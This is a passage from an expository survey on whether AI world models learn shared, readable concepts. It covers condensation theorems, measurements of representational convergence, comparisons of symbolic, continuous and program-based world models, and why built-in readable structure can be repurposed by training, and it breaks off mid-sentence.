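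A vocabulary can also change because the questions change. In the example with A, B and C, suppose people begin to ask a third question, which requires B and C. B and C were each needed for only one question before, but now each needs a notebook shared by two questions. Bob's habit of recording whether A and B are equal, which worked perfectly before, is now less efficient because the new question requires B itself. Bob has to redefine a concept even though the answers to the old questions haven't changed.

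New questions can also split concepts. If every question that involves A also involves B, one notebook can hold both, but if a question involves only A, separate notebooks reduce the amount that has to be read. If people who used to ask only about the two stairway switches start to ask about the lamp as well, a perfect condensation becomes impossible.

Eisenstat calls these variables "given" instead of "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. They may even be abstract concepts the learner already believes in. The theorem therefore shows how agreement about some variables leads to agreement about others, but it doesn't explain where the first variables come from. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to look for common ground between agents without assuming one correct way to represent the world.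 But Demski points out that, for fixed givens, the mathematics still identifies a correct set of latents, up to translation.

### Free computation and an artificial desk

Condensation sets no limit on how long the clerks at the information desk can think, so an encrypted notebook would score as well as a readable one of the same length. One commenter on Demski's review worries that mathematical theories of this kind start out too general, need questionable assumptions to prove anything, and leave out crucial matters such as computing time. Demski had replied to the same commenter's earlier doubts that Eisenstat's theorem gives some evidence that different minds organise the same problem in similar ways. Demski also sees some hope in the way condensation derives readability from usefulness, since making a system readable might then mean giving up less usefulness. This is a reasonable motive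 for research, but the theorem, like the one for natural latents, doesn't guarantee a translation that is practical to compute.

Demski also finds the retrieval rule hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. Another commenter objected that one notebook per question is always perfect. That would be true if visitors asked one question at a time. The shared notebook for A helps only because some visitors ask two. But "What are A, B and C?" could count as one complicated question with its own notebook. If the clerks could also follow instructions about which notebooks to fetch, instead of fetching every notebook with a matching tag, the most efficient policy would be to store each possible answer separately, and shared concepts would be unnecessary.

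Demski suggests fixing this by penalising storage as well as retrieval. Storing every answer separately would then incur a large penalty, as would fetching a fully compressed file for every question. Shared concepts might be the best compromise between these extremes, though it isn't known whether an equally neat correspondence theorem would hold in that case. A commenter adds that some AI memory systems already store documents with tags or summaries, so the rule may suit them better than it suits a mind.

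### First measurements on language models

The theory describes a good vocabulary but does not provide a way to find one. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) used the score to compare existing methods for extracting features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. The givens were the tokens at each position in 50,000 short pieces of text. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable, tagged it with the positions it was correlated with, and measured how many bits this saved compared with storing every token separately.

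On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, sparse autoencoders achieved 86% of the best possible saving. They did much better than principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most, and better than random directions. The methods ranked in the same order on the opening words of children's stories, but the gaps were smaller. The best feature for the stories detected "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight positions at once.

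PCA scored best on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had appeared earlier. Each method could use four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder used each of its features to detect one particular word. Each word appears 2% of the time, so the four features together provide only about 0.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. PCA's features each covered about 20% of the words and could provide up to 2.9 bits together. The score therefore depends on whether a method's features suit the kind of concept in the data, and four features may have been too few for the autoencoder.

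The choice of givens also mattered. On random passages from the web, no method saved or lost more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text has no shared concepts, because no one would ask about "the fifth token" of a random passage. Grammatical units might be better givens.

Kirchner did not test the correspondence theorem. A test would need at least two condensations of the same data, each with a good score. One simple way to do this would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting weights and check whether their tagged concepts determine each other. Paulo and Belrose's finding that many features fail to reappear does not show how this test would turn out, because they compared features one at a time, and the theorem guarantees a match only between bundles.

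## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two learners' concepts must correspond, but they don't show that training produces learners that meet those conditions. Researchers have looked for theoretical reasons to expect that it does, and have compared trained networks to see how similar they are.

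### Three reasons to expect shared concepts

Most people think of a water bottle as an object and its left half as only part of one. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (Wentworth, 2025) describes three ways to explain why very different learners might agree about this.

Agents benefit from concepts that translate between models. Two people can communicate with a word only if they attach roughly matching concepts to it. An agent also has a reason to build its goals on concepts that will still work after its own model changes. The natural latent theorem shows which concepts translate, but not that an agent trained only to predict will prefer them.

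Another explanation is that the environment destroys most information. In a gas, small errors in measuring the molecules grow so quickly that only a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, remain useful for prediction. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is a similar result about messages that pass through many stages. Information is lost unless most stages copy it almost perfectly. If each person in a chain passes on a yes-or-no message and gets it wrong 1% of the time, the message is right only about 57% of the time after 100 people. Learners far from an event can therefore learn only from the information that reaches them, however they are built.

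The remaining explanation concerns the learners themselves. The parts of a network exchange information through internal interfaces. If the vast majority of parameter settings that predict well use similar interfaces, separate training runs will probably find similar ones. Wentworth admits this might not be true. Ideally, all three approaches would pick out the same concepts.

One reader thinks interfaces can't correspond to human concepts in any simple way, because people connect their concepts differently in different contexts and an interface with a fixed structure can't. For example, a block's colour matters to someone sorting blocks but not to someone stacking them. This objection is Ruthenis's problem of shifting structures again. Transformers are less rigid than this reader assumes, because their attention heads move different information depending on the input, but this also makes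 their interfaces harder to identify.

### Measuring similarity

Units in separately trained networks don't correspond one to one, so researchers give the networks the same inputs and compare which ones each network represents as similar. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

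A common measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n inputs, it finds the k other inputs that produce the most similar activity in network A, and does the same for network B. If A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for input i, then

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Suppose k is 2. If one network's nearest neighbours for "dog" are "wolf" and "cat", and the other's are "wolf" and "fox", the networks share one neighbour out of two, so "dog" scores 0.5. The overlap is the average score over all inputs. It is 1 if the networks share every neighbour, and about k/(n − 1) if they are unrelated.

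Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

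They suggest several causes. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also work out what networks would converge to in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Its best solution gives observations a and b the similarity

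⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where f(a) is the network's activity for a, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, and c is a constant. If leashes occur near dogs 20 times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 3. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and either was enough to identify the event, pictures and sentences would have the same probabilities. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

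Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech, and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. More detailed captions increased the overlap, but in the Wikipedia test it reached only 0.16. That test used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the models shared about 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance.

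### Do larger models only look more alike?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity give larger models higher scores even when the models are unrelated. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once and ranges from 0 to 1. Its chance level rises with layer width. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

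To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, a raw score s becomes

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4. When they applied this rescaling to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

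Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this correction can also remove a trend. For one family of language models, it turned an upward trend (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges.

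They also explain why neighbour overlap tends to fall on larger test sets. Ten neighbours make up 1% of 1,000 inputs but only 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger test measures much finer distinctions. Two networks may both place spaniels near terriers but differ on which two photographs of spaniels are most alike. A high score on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that the networks' finer concepts match.

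### A shared world or shared data?

Even when models agree, the reason may be that people produced their data. Photographs show things that people thought worth photographing, and texts describe many of the same things in human categories. A vision model and a language model both need a concept of cars to predict such data. Sceptics therefore argue that models are converging on a human-scale description of the world, and that models trained on protein folding or the distribution of galaxies might develop quite different concepts. Combining all these data might not produce a single vocabulary either, because people would still have chosen what to measure, and physical theories that work at different scales don't always fit together smoothly.

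The sceptics extend this argument to the gas. To define its entropy, a physicist has to divide the molecules' possible positions and speeds into cells, and the laws of motion don't determine how. But changing the size of the cells only shifts a given gas's entropy by a constant and doesn't affect its energy. The example shows that human choices affect some summaries, but not that the useful ones are arbitrary.

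*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes convergence to shared needs. In its example, a bat's world model and a bee's are similar where the animals' niches overlap and different elsewhere, and neither is more correct. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most data have features that are hard to translate.

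Two studies of models trained on scientific data suggest that convergence isn't limited to pictures and descriptions of everyday life. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven models of how atoms interact organise atomic environments in very similar ways, despite differences in their design and data. Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, in *The Platonic Universe*, compared models on observations of galaxies and found that overlap generally increased with model capacity. But each study covers one scientific field, so neither shows that models of atoms and models of galaxies would share concepts with each other.

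### World models with different eyes

A world model also has to predict the effects of actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to do this in the same environment makes different models more alike. They used DINO-WM, in which a fixed image encoder turns each picture into features and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learns to predict the next picture's features. The encoders were several sizes of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with text), MAE (which learned to fill in missing parts of images) and ResNet, an older convolutional design.

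Every predictor minimised the average of

‖ψ(z₁, …, z_t, a₁, …, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²,

where ψ is the predictor, z_t the features at time t and a_t the action. The objective was the same for all of them, but each predicted its own encoder's features, so the targets differed.

Li and colleagues trained the models in five simulated environments and compared them with a reference predictor that used the smallest DINOv2 encoder and had completed ten passes through the training data. In most environments, the SigLIP and MAE predictors increasingly overlapped with the reference as they trained, while the ResNet predictor stayed much less similar. The ResNet predictor's design may be the reason, but it also performed poorly on most of the tasks. In a block-pushing task, for example, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference.

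The encoders were already somewhat similar, but the overlap was usually lower in the barely trained predictors and then often rose during training. This supports the idea that learning to predict creates some of the similarity, rather than the predictors inheriting all of it from the encoders. With longer training, the overlap rose, fell or levelled off, depending on the model and environment. *Social-JEPA* (2026) also reports matching geometry in independently trained world models.

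To test whether the similarity was useful, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapter networks to translate between them. The table shows the planning success rates in per cent.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (original model) | 100 | 90 |
| SigLIP | SigLIP (original model) | 100 | 86 |
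| MAE | MAE (original model) | 88 | 56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84 | 42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

Combining the two best models lowered planning success by 10 to 24 percentage points in the maze and 22 to 28 in the wall task. When MAE supplied the first three layers, planning in the wall task almost always failed. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAE's weaker planning, since an adapter can't supply information that the first layers lack. But planning succeeded 56% of the time (the paper's text gives 66%) when MAE's own later layers followed the same three layers, so those three must have contained much useful information that the adapters failed to translate.

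The paper's summary score makes the losses look smaller because it divides the combined model's success rate by the product of the two original rates. In the wall task, SigLIP followed by MAE scores 0.50 / (0.86 × 0.56) ≈ 1.04, which looks like perfect retention even though the combined model did worse than either original.

### Similar geometry, different concepts

Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show that two models have the same concepts. For example, the 512 equivalent versions of Ajith and Chamzas's block model have exactly the same geometry, but their labels aren't interchangeable. The geometry is the same because flipping the same bit in every state doesn't change how many bits any two states differ by.

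Geometry also does not determine how to divide a network's activity into features, since Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries divided the same layer of the same network differently.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Even if two networks responded the same way to every test image, their similarity wouldn't settle which description was right. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

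### Adding new cities to a trained model

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) studied how representations converge and later change, using a world whose true structure is known. The world consists of 5,075 real cities, each with a code such as c_0865. Transformers learned to answer up to seven types of geometric question about the cities, including the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two lines between cities cross. The training data contained the codes and the answers, but not the coordinates.

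Models trained on one type of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Learning distances produced thread-like shapes, while learning angles produced shapes closer to a flat map. Models trained on two or three types were much more alike, even when they had no type in common, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. This supports the idea that training on more tasks leaves fewer workable representations. The models were all built the same way, so differences in width or depth can't explain the increase, but the experiment doesn't show whether models with different designs would also converge.

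Park then took a model trained on all seven types of question and added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. Ideally, the model would learn the cities' locations from one type of question and use them to answer the others. After further training on angles, it could use the new cities much better in every type of question, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances.

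Park also tried all 21 pairs of question types, expecting each pair to work at least as well as the better of its two types alone. The pairs that consistently did worse than this all included distance, the type whose single-task models had been least similar to the others.

To see what had gone wrong, Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from the model's activity for 4,000 of the original cities, then applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors on Atlantis were nearly ten times as large when the extra training included distances as when it didn't. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location wasn't the problem. Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in a part of the activity space that the other tasks don't use. The experiment doesn't identify that part or explain why distance has this effect, and the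 models were small.

The Atlantis cities have coordinates like all the others, so representing them required no new concept. Yet the model seems to represent position one way for the old cities and another way for the new ones. A person who had labelled the probe's outputs "latitude" and "longitude" would still get accurate readings for the original cities but badly wrong ones for Atlantis. Learning about new places had this effect even though the model's arrangement of the cities had been essentially fixed since the first 15% or so of its original training, and even though training on several tasks had made such models agree with one another.

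## Whether one form of symbol is enough

Two models can represent the same concept in different forms. For a cup, "full" might be a true-or-false predicate, a volume that has reached its limit, or a condition implicit in code. The form matters when the vocabulary changes, because a distinction that needs one new symbol in one form may need hundreds in another.

In principle, one form is enough. Any general programming language can express every model that a computer can run, and switching languages changes a model's description length by a limited amount. If L_A(M) is the length of the shortest description of model M in language A, then

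L_A(M) ≤ L_B(M) + c,

where c is the length of a program in A that interprets B. The constant c is the same for every model, so it hardly matters when there is an enormous amount of data to explain. It matters a great deal for a robot. A hundred attempts at stacking, each recorded as a success or a failure, contain at most 100 bits to explain, and an interpreter can easily take thousands. The practical question is which forms keep a model short, learnable and readable when data and computing time are limited.

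### Four descriptions of a tap

Suppose a tap runs at 50 ml a second into a 300 ml cup. The cup is full after six seconds, and then water runs onto the floor. Before-and-after rules on predicates could describe this as follows:

```
open-tap   before: tap closed
           after:  tap open
wait       before: tap open, cup under tap, cup not full
           after:  cup full
wait       before: tap open, cup under tap, cup full
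           after:  water on floor
```

These rules make the causes of a spill easy to read, and a planner can search them quickly. But they change the state only when the robot takes the right action, and they treat every action as instantaneous. If the robot opens the tap and spends ten seconds fetching a plate, the cup is still empty in the model, while the real cup has received 500 ml and spilled 200 ml. A designer could divide time into ticks and add a predicate for each water level, but ticks of a tenth of a second would require 60 levels. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *ExoPredicator* that learning such rules becomes combinatorially harder as the time steps get finer.

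A process with a delay separates the filling from the robot's actions:

```
fill       starts when:       tap open, cup under tap
           needs throughout:  tap open, cup under tap
           after about 6 s:   cup full
overflow   starts when:       tap open, cup under tap, cup full
           after a moment:    water on floor
```

The robot can now plan to fetch the plate if that takes less than six seconds. Interruptions are harder to represent. If the robot closes the tap after three seconds and then reopens it, the process restarts with a predicted delay of six seconds, although the cup needs only three more. A robot that relied on this prediction would spill 150 ml. In Liang and colleagues' version, the delay is also defined for the process and not for the cup, so a 600 ml jug would need either its own process or a much less precise delay.

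A continuous law with discrete switches keeps track of the volume v, in millilitres, at each second t:

v(t + 1) = v(t) + 50 if the tap is open and v(t) < 300, and v(t + 1) = v(t) otherwise.

The law has three modes, for a closed tap, a filling cup and an overflowing cup. It handles interruptions because v keeps its value while the tap is closed, and adapting it to a larger cup changes only one number. But with fixed time steps, the law can miss the exact moment when the mode switches. In a 320 ml cup, v would go from 300 to 350 in one step, exceeding the cup's capacity. The law also leaves out which cup is under which tap, a relation that a predicate expresses directly. With three possible modes for each cup, three cups under three taps can be in 27 combinations of modes.

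The last version is a short program:

```
def step(cup, tap, floor, seconds):
    if tap.is_open and cup.is_under(tap):
        cup.water += tap.flow * seconds
        extra = max(0, cup.water - cup.size)
        cup.water -= extra
        floor.water += extra
```

This works for any cup, tap or interruption, and it gives the right spill even for a single ten-second step. But "full" is no longer a separate item that a person or a planner can look up, so a reader has to work out that the cup is full when `cup.water` equals `cup.size`. A planner generally has to run such a program to find out what it does, and a learner has far more possible programs to search than rules.

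### Processes that run without the robot

ExoPredicator, the system that Liang and colleagues built, learns processes with delays for simulated robots. A language model proposes predicates and conditions, and a statistical score that favours short models selects among them. Each process has a strength W, and facts have a general tendency to stay as they are, with strength W_F. When one process reaches the end of its delay, its effect occurs with probability

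exp(W) / (exp(W) + exp(W_F)).

With W = 5 and W_F = 2, this is about 95%. The planner jumps from one change to the next instead of simulating every moment, and the robot can choose to wait until something changes.

Liang and colleagues tested ExoPredicator in five environments, in which a robot makes coffee, waters plants, boils water, topples dominoes or blows a ball through a maze with fans. Training began with one or two tasks and a demonstration of each. After at most three rounds of practice, ExoPredicator solved nearly all of the 50 test tasks in the coffee, domino and fan environments, and over 80% in the other two. It learned between one and four outside processes per environment. In four of the five environments, it did at least as well as a hand-written model, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the delays and strengths ExoPredicator learned.

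The water-boiling environment closely resembles the tap example. ExoPredicator learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that it spills when the jug underneath is full. A process applies only when all its conditions hold, so representing both causes of a spill requires two processes, and the system found only one.

To compare processes with before-and-after rules, Liang and colleagues ran an earlier system, VisualPredicator, and gave it all the hand-made predicates it needed. It tried to learn the outside processes as different results of doing nothing, and it did much worse. One reason is that its rules contain no delays. The other is that a rule's preconditions could mention only objects that appeared in its action or effects, and the action of doing nothing mentions only the robot. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the poorer performance came from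 the form of the rules.

Another test kept the hand-made processes but gave them all the same delay, and the planner then solved almost no tasks. In the domino environment, it classified most tasks as impossible. Accurate timing is clearly essential in these environments, but the test didn't try a different form of symbol, such as rules with a clock, which might still have worked with the right delays.

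### Models written as programs

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, write a world model as a collection of separate laws in code. Their system, OneLife, gives each law a condition and an effect, like a planning rule, but the effect assigns a probability to each possible value of the quantities it covers. A law about zombies, for example, predicts where a zombie will move and makes no prediction about the player's tools. If several active laws cover the same quantity o, OneLife combines them as

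p(o = v) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ,

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θᵢ is the law's learned weight. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right. A weight of 1 keeps these odds of four to one, while a weight of ½ reduces them to two to one.

The data came from a single episode of Crafter-OO, a version of a survival game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting. A language model played without rewards, instructed to discover as much as it could about how the game works. A language model then proposed many small laws to explain each observed change. Khan and colleagues tested the resulting models by having them rank the true next state against altered versions that break the game's rules.

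| Method for setting the laws' weights | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, with no laws | 8.5% | 0.322 | 0.809 |
| Method from PoE-World, an earlier system | 10.8% | 0.351 | 0.071 |
| No learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 0.057 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 0.058 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r, where r is the true state's place in the ranking. The edit distance is the number of corrections a predicted state needs, divided by the number of entries in the state. OneLife's learned weights improved the ranking but not the edit distance, and even the full system ranked the true state first less than one time in five.

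Khan and colleagues also simulated two plans in each of three situations, and OneLife picked the better plan every time. For example, it favoured making a sword before fighting zombies. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is modest evidence. Every version in the table except random guessing uses the same kind of laws, so the comparison tests how to weight laws in code, not whether another form of symbol would work better. OneLife also received the full state of the game as structured text, so it didn't have to ground its symbols in images.

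*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents the Model Synthesis Architecture, which builds a new, small probabilistic program for each situation. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, translates a short story and some questions into code, lists relevant background facts, sketches which variables depend on which, and then writes the program. The program generates many random versions of the events, keeps those that match the story, and uses them to estimate the answers.

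The stories were about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In one, an athlete named Kay pulls a shoulder muscle in the first match, and the generated program multiplies Kay's strength by 0.7 after the injury. A fixed model of tug-of-war would have no variable for this injury, but a new program can include one.

Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with human judgments in three experiments, with 78, 80 and 20 participants. They also tested the same language model without a program, having it either answer directly or reason in words first. The programs generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Their advantage over the language model alone was largest in the third experiment, which included unexpected details that other participants had written. In the biathlon stories, the approaches did about equally well.

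The version that reasons in words is a useful comparison because it removes the symbolic program and keeps the language model. But the experiments measured agreement with people rather than accuracy. Llama-3.1 is also an old model, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to answer better on their own and write better programs.

The programs often failed when the order of events mattered. Many didn't represent that an injury affects only later matches until Wong and colleagues supplied a library of functions about time, with an example of how to use it. The programming language could already express "in any earlier match", but the language model struggled to build that concept on its own. So a language that can express a concept is little help if the learner can't find the right expression.

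### Discrete choices and continuous motion

Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, propose building world models from two standard components. A hidden Markov model has a finite set of hidden states, a table of the probabilities of moving between them, and a table of the observations each state is likely to produce. A switching linear dynamical system follows

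x(t + 1) = B_k x(t) + noise,

where x is a list of continuous quantities, k is the current mode, and B_k is that mode's matrix. For the tap, x could be the pair (volume, 1), and the matrix for filling would add 50 times the second entry to the first. In the version they favour, x also affects which mode comes next, so a full cup can trigger overflowing. A discrete layer can represent the plan and set the starting conditions for a continuous layer below it.

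The discrete component could do both jobs, because any continuous quantity can be rounded to a finite set of values. Da Costa and colleagues object that this scales poorly. If its contents are measured to the nearest millilitre, a 300 ml cup has 301 possible states. Unless the model treats the cups separately, two cups have 90,601 states and ten have about 6 × 10²⁴.

Restricting the components also makes the model's structure easier to learn. Ten variables allow more than 10¹² possible diagrams of which variables directly affect which. Da Costa and colleagues mostly fix the diagram and search over four settings: how far the model extends in time, how many levels it has, how many independent factors it separates, and how much memory it has through quantities such as velocity.

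Da Costa and colleagues base their evidence on a review of earlier systems. One of them, AXIOM, gives each object a type and predicts its motion by switching between linear laws. In simplified Atari-style games, it was competitive with strong neural systems, including DreamerV3, while using far fewer parameters. In the robotics and behavioural studies they review, people wrote the structure by hand. Da Costa and colleagues report no test that removes one of the two components, and they say that learning structure and parameters together at scale is still an unsolved problem.

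A purely continuous model has a different problem, because planning still involves discrete choices. *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (Pan, Liu and Mao, 2026) defines a useful symbol as a discrete commitment that makes the rest of the planning problem easier to solve without ruling out the best solution. For example, once you have decided to carry a bag to the office, you can plan your route without planning the bag's motion separately.

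Suppose a robot has three jobs worth one point each, but any two of them need the same tool, so it can do only one. A fast solver that allows fractions will plan half of each job for a total of 1.5 points, which is impossible. Using one yes-or-no symbol for whether the robot does the first job splits the problem into two easy ones, so the planner doesn't have to search all eight combinations of jobs. In both cases, the solver gives the correct maximum of one point, which a plan without fractions can achieve.

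For a class of planning problems with linear constraints, Pan and colleagues define k as the smallest number of such symbols needed to make the rest exactly solvable in this way. The planner then has at most 2ᵏ cases to consider. Finding the smallest set is hard, so their algorithm adds a symbol whenever a check finds an obstacle. SkillWrapper invents predicates in a similar way, but in response to a wrong prediction rather than a problem that's hard to solve.

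When a neural network scores possible plans, the discrete choices reappear as valleys in the scores, where lower is better. Suppose two valleys have minimum scores of 0 and 2, separated by a ridge at 5. A solver that starts in the worse valley and can climb only 1 unit will stay there, so it needs a symbol for which side of the ridge to search, but a solver that can climb 3 units can cross the ridge without one. By this definition, a better solver could make part of the vocabulary unnecessary even if the world and the data stayed the same. Pan and colleagues found that their symbols reduced the computation needed for planning while preserving solution quality in simulated and real-robot tasks. For neural networks, however, they can check the required property only on samples.

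### Several formats or one base language

In the perspective article *Discovering Hybrid World Representations with Co-Evolving Foundation Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose world representations with several levels and mixed formats. They suggest that large pretrained models could help find this structure through distillation, continual learning from interaction, or combinations of several models.

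The limits of a purely symbolic system show why someone might want this. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) describes a system that assumes the symbolic rules are completely known, changes are deterministic, and concepts are fully visible in a single observation. A cup filling under the tap would violate the last assumption, because a photograph of it doesn't show how fast the water is rising. The paper suggests adding learned continuous components to handle continuous variables and anything the known rules leave out.

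The alternative is one base language in which a system defines more specialised languages as it needs them. Wong and colleagues take a step towards this by writing every model in one general language for probabilistic programs. They suggest that future systems could add successful concepts to that language.

A system that uses several formats has to translate between them, and the translations can become inconsistent. Suppose an image classifier decides when the predicate "full" applies, while a continuous law uses a limit of 300 ml. If retraining makes the classifier label a cup holding 240 ml as full, the symbolic planner will close the tap at that point and record a full cup, while the continuous law still allows another 60 ml.

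A single format can hide structure in long encodings, as with the 60 water levels in the predicate version of the tap, and it doesn't guarantee consistent names. When Wong and colleagues' system translated the statement that Kay hadn't slept enough, one run negated a predicate named `got_enough_sleep_last_night`, and another created `didnt_get_enough_sleep_last_night`. Both predicates are readable and in the same programming language, but a program comparing the two vocabularies would still have to work out that they are opposites.

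Defining specialised forms within a base language avoids some of the long encodings, but the definitions themselves add to the total description length. Suppose a library for delayed processes takes 2,000 bits and reduces the description of each process from 350 bits to 200. It shortens the total only if the model has at least 14 such processes. The translation into the base language is itself a program, so people can run and check it. Someone or something still has to find the right definitions, and Wong and colleagues' system needed help finding the ones for time. The model also still needs a classifier that connects "full" to camera images.

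### Planning without one of the forms

*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a system loses without one form of symbol. The researchers trained two neural networks to predict how objects move when a robot picks one up and places it somewhere. The networks have the same design and training objective, except for one function in the middle. In one network, this function pushes internal values towards 0 or 1, and these values become predicates of single objects and pairs of objects. In the other, the function allows any value in between, which helps the network predict positions accurately.

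The symbolic network supplies rules for ordinary planning software. Because the same symbols can cover situations that turn out differently, each rule lists several outcomes with their observed frequencies. The system samples one outcome for each rule, looks for a plan, and repeats this many times. It then checks the plans with the continuous network, starting with the one it found most often. It accepts a plan if the predicted final positions are close enough to the goal. If no plan passes, it searches with only the continuous network.

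In these tasks, the full system solved more problems than the purely symbolic baselines. Continuous search alone was about as successful as the full system but took much more computation, so the symbols mainly made planning faster.

Dogangun and colleagues trained two networks because they think it is hard to make a single model both discrete enough for symbolic rules and precise enough for continuous search. They report that tests of both kinds of planning supported this choice. The results favour using two forms when computing time is limited. The results are weaker evidence about world models in general, because the robot received the objects' positions and types directly and could only pick up and place them. It didn't have to track a process that continues by itself, such as a running tap.

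## Building readable structure in, and how learning misuses it

Whatever form a symbol takes, its meaning depends on training, so someone has to work it out afterward. A designer could try to avoid this work by fixing the meaning of each part of the model before training. One variable would stand for strawberries and another for position, and training would fill in the details. Robots that take predicate names from a language model use a version of this plan, though their classifiers don't always match the names.

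If the plan worked, a designer could write a goal about diamonds by pointing to the part of the model reserved for them. The main objection is that training selects for good predictions, so it doesn't favour the intended use of the structure over an unintended one that predicts equally well.

### A computer inside the simulator

Suppose someone with unlimited computing power wants a world model in which they can find the parts that represent diamonds. They could search all possible programs for short ones that predict their observations, an idealised method called Solomonoff induction. But the successful programs could have any internal organisation, so nobody would know which parts represented diamonds.

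A more readable approach is to write part of the model by hand. The designer takes a quantum-chemistry simulator, which calculates how atoms and electrons behave, and makes it the model's fixed rule of change. The search can then choose only a starting state s₀ and a bridging law b, which converts a simulated state into a predicted observation and stays the same at every step. The prediction for time t is

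o(t) = b(Fᵗ(s₀)),

where F is the simulator and Fᵗ means running it for t steps. The simulator receives no observations while it runs, so s₀ has to contain all the necessary information about the world. The designer knows how the simulator stores carbon atoms, and should be able to find a diamond by looking for the right arrangement of them.

But a simulator of matter can also simulate a computer. The search could choose a starting state that contains a huge computer made of simulated atoms, which runs a different model of the world. The bridging law would read the computer's output. The predictions could be excellent, but a designer who looked for carbon atoms would find only parts of the computer. Any information about real diamonds would be in the computer's memory, in an unknown code.

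This solution would probably predict better than the intended one. The simulator makes approximation errors, ignores gravity and calculates every particle in the same detail. The program on the simulated computer could include gravity and concentrate on the details that affect the observations.

The designer could try to ban computers from the starting state, but that would rule out only one unintended use among many. Restricting the bridging law might not help either. If b could report only the light that reaches a certain point, the computer could control a screen in front of that point. The intended solutions are probably a small minority of those that predict well, and the search has no information about which ones they are.

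Nobody can run a search this powerful, but small networks can have a similar problem. In their 1997 paper on the LSTM, a recurrent network with special cells for long-term memory, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warned that early in training the network tends to use those cells as constant offsets instead of memories.

### Structure that allows only one use

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, show how strict a restriction may have to be. In one dimension, a layer computes

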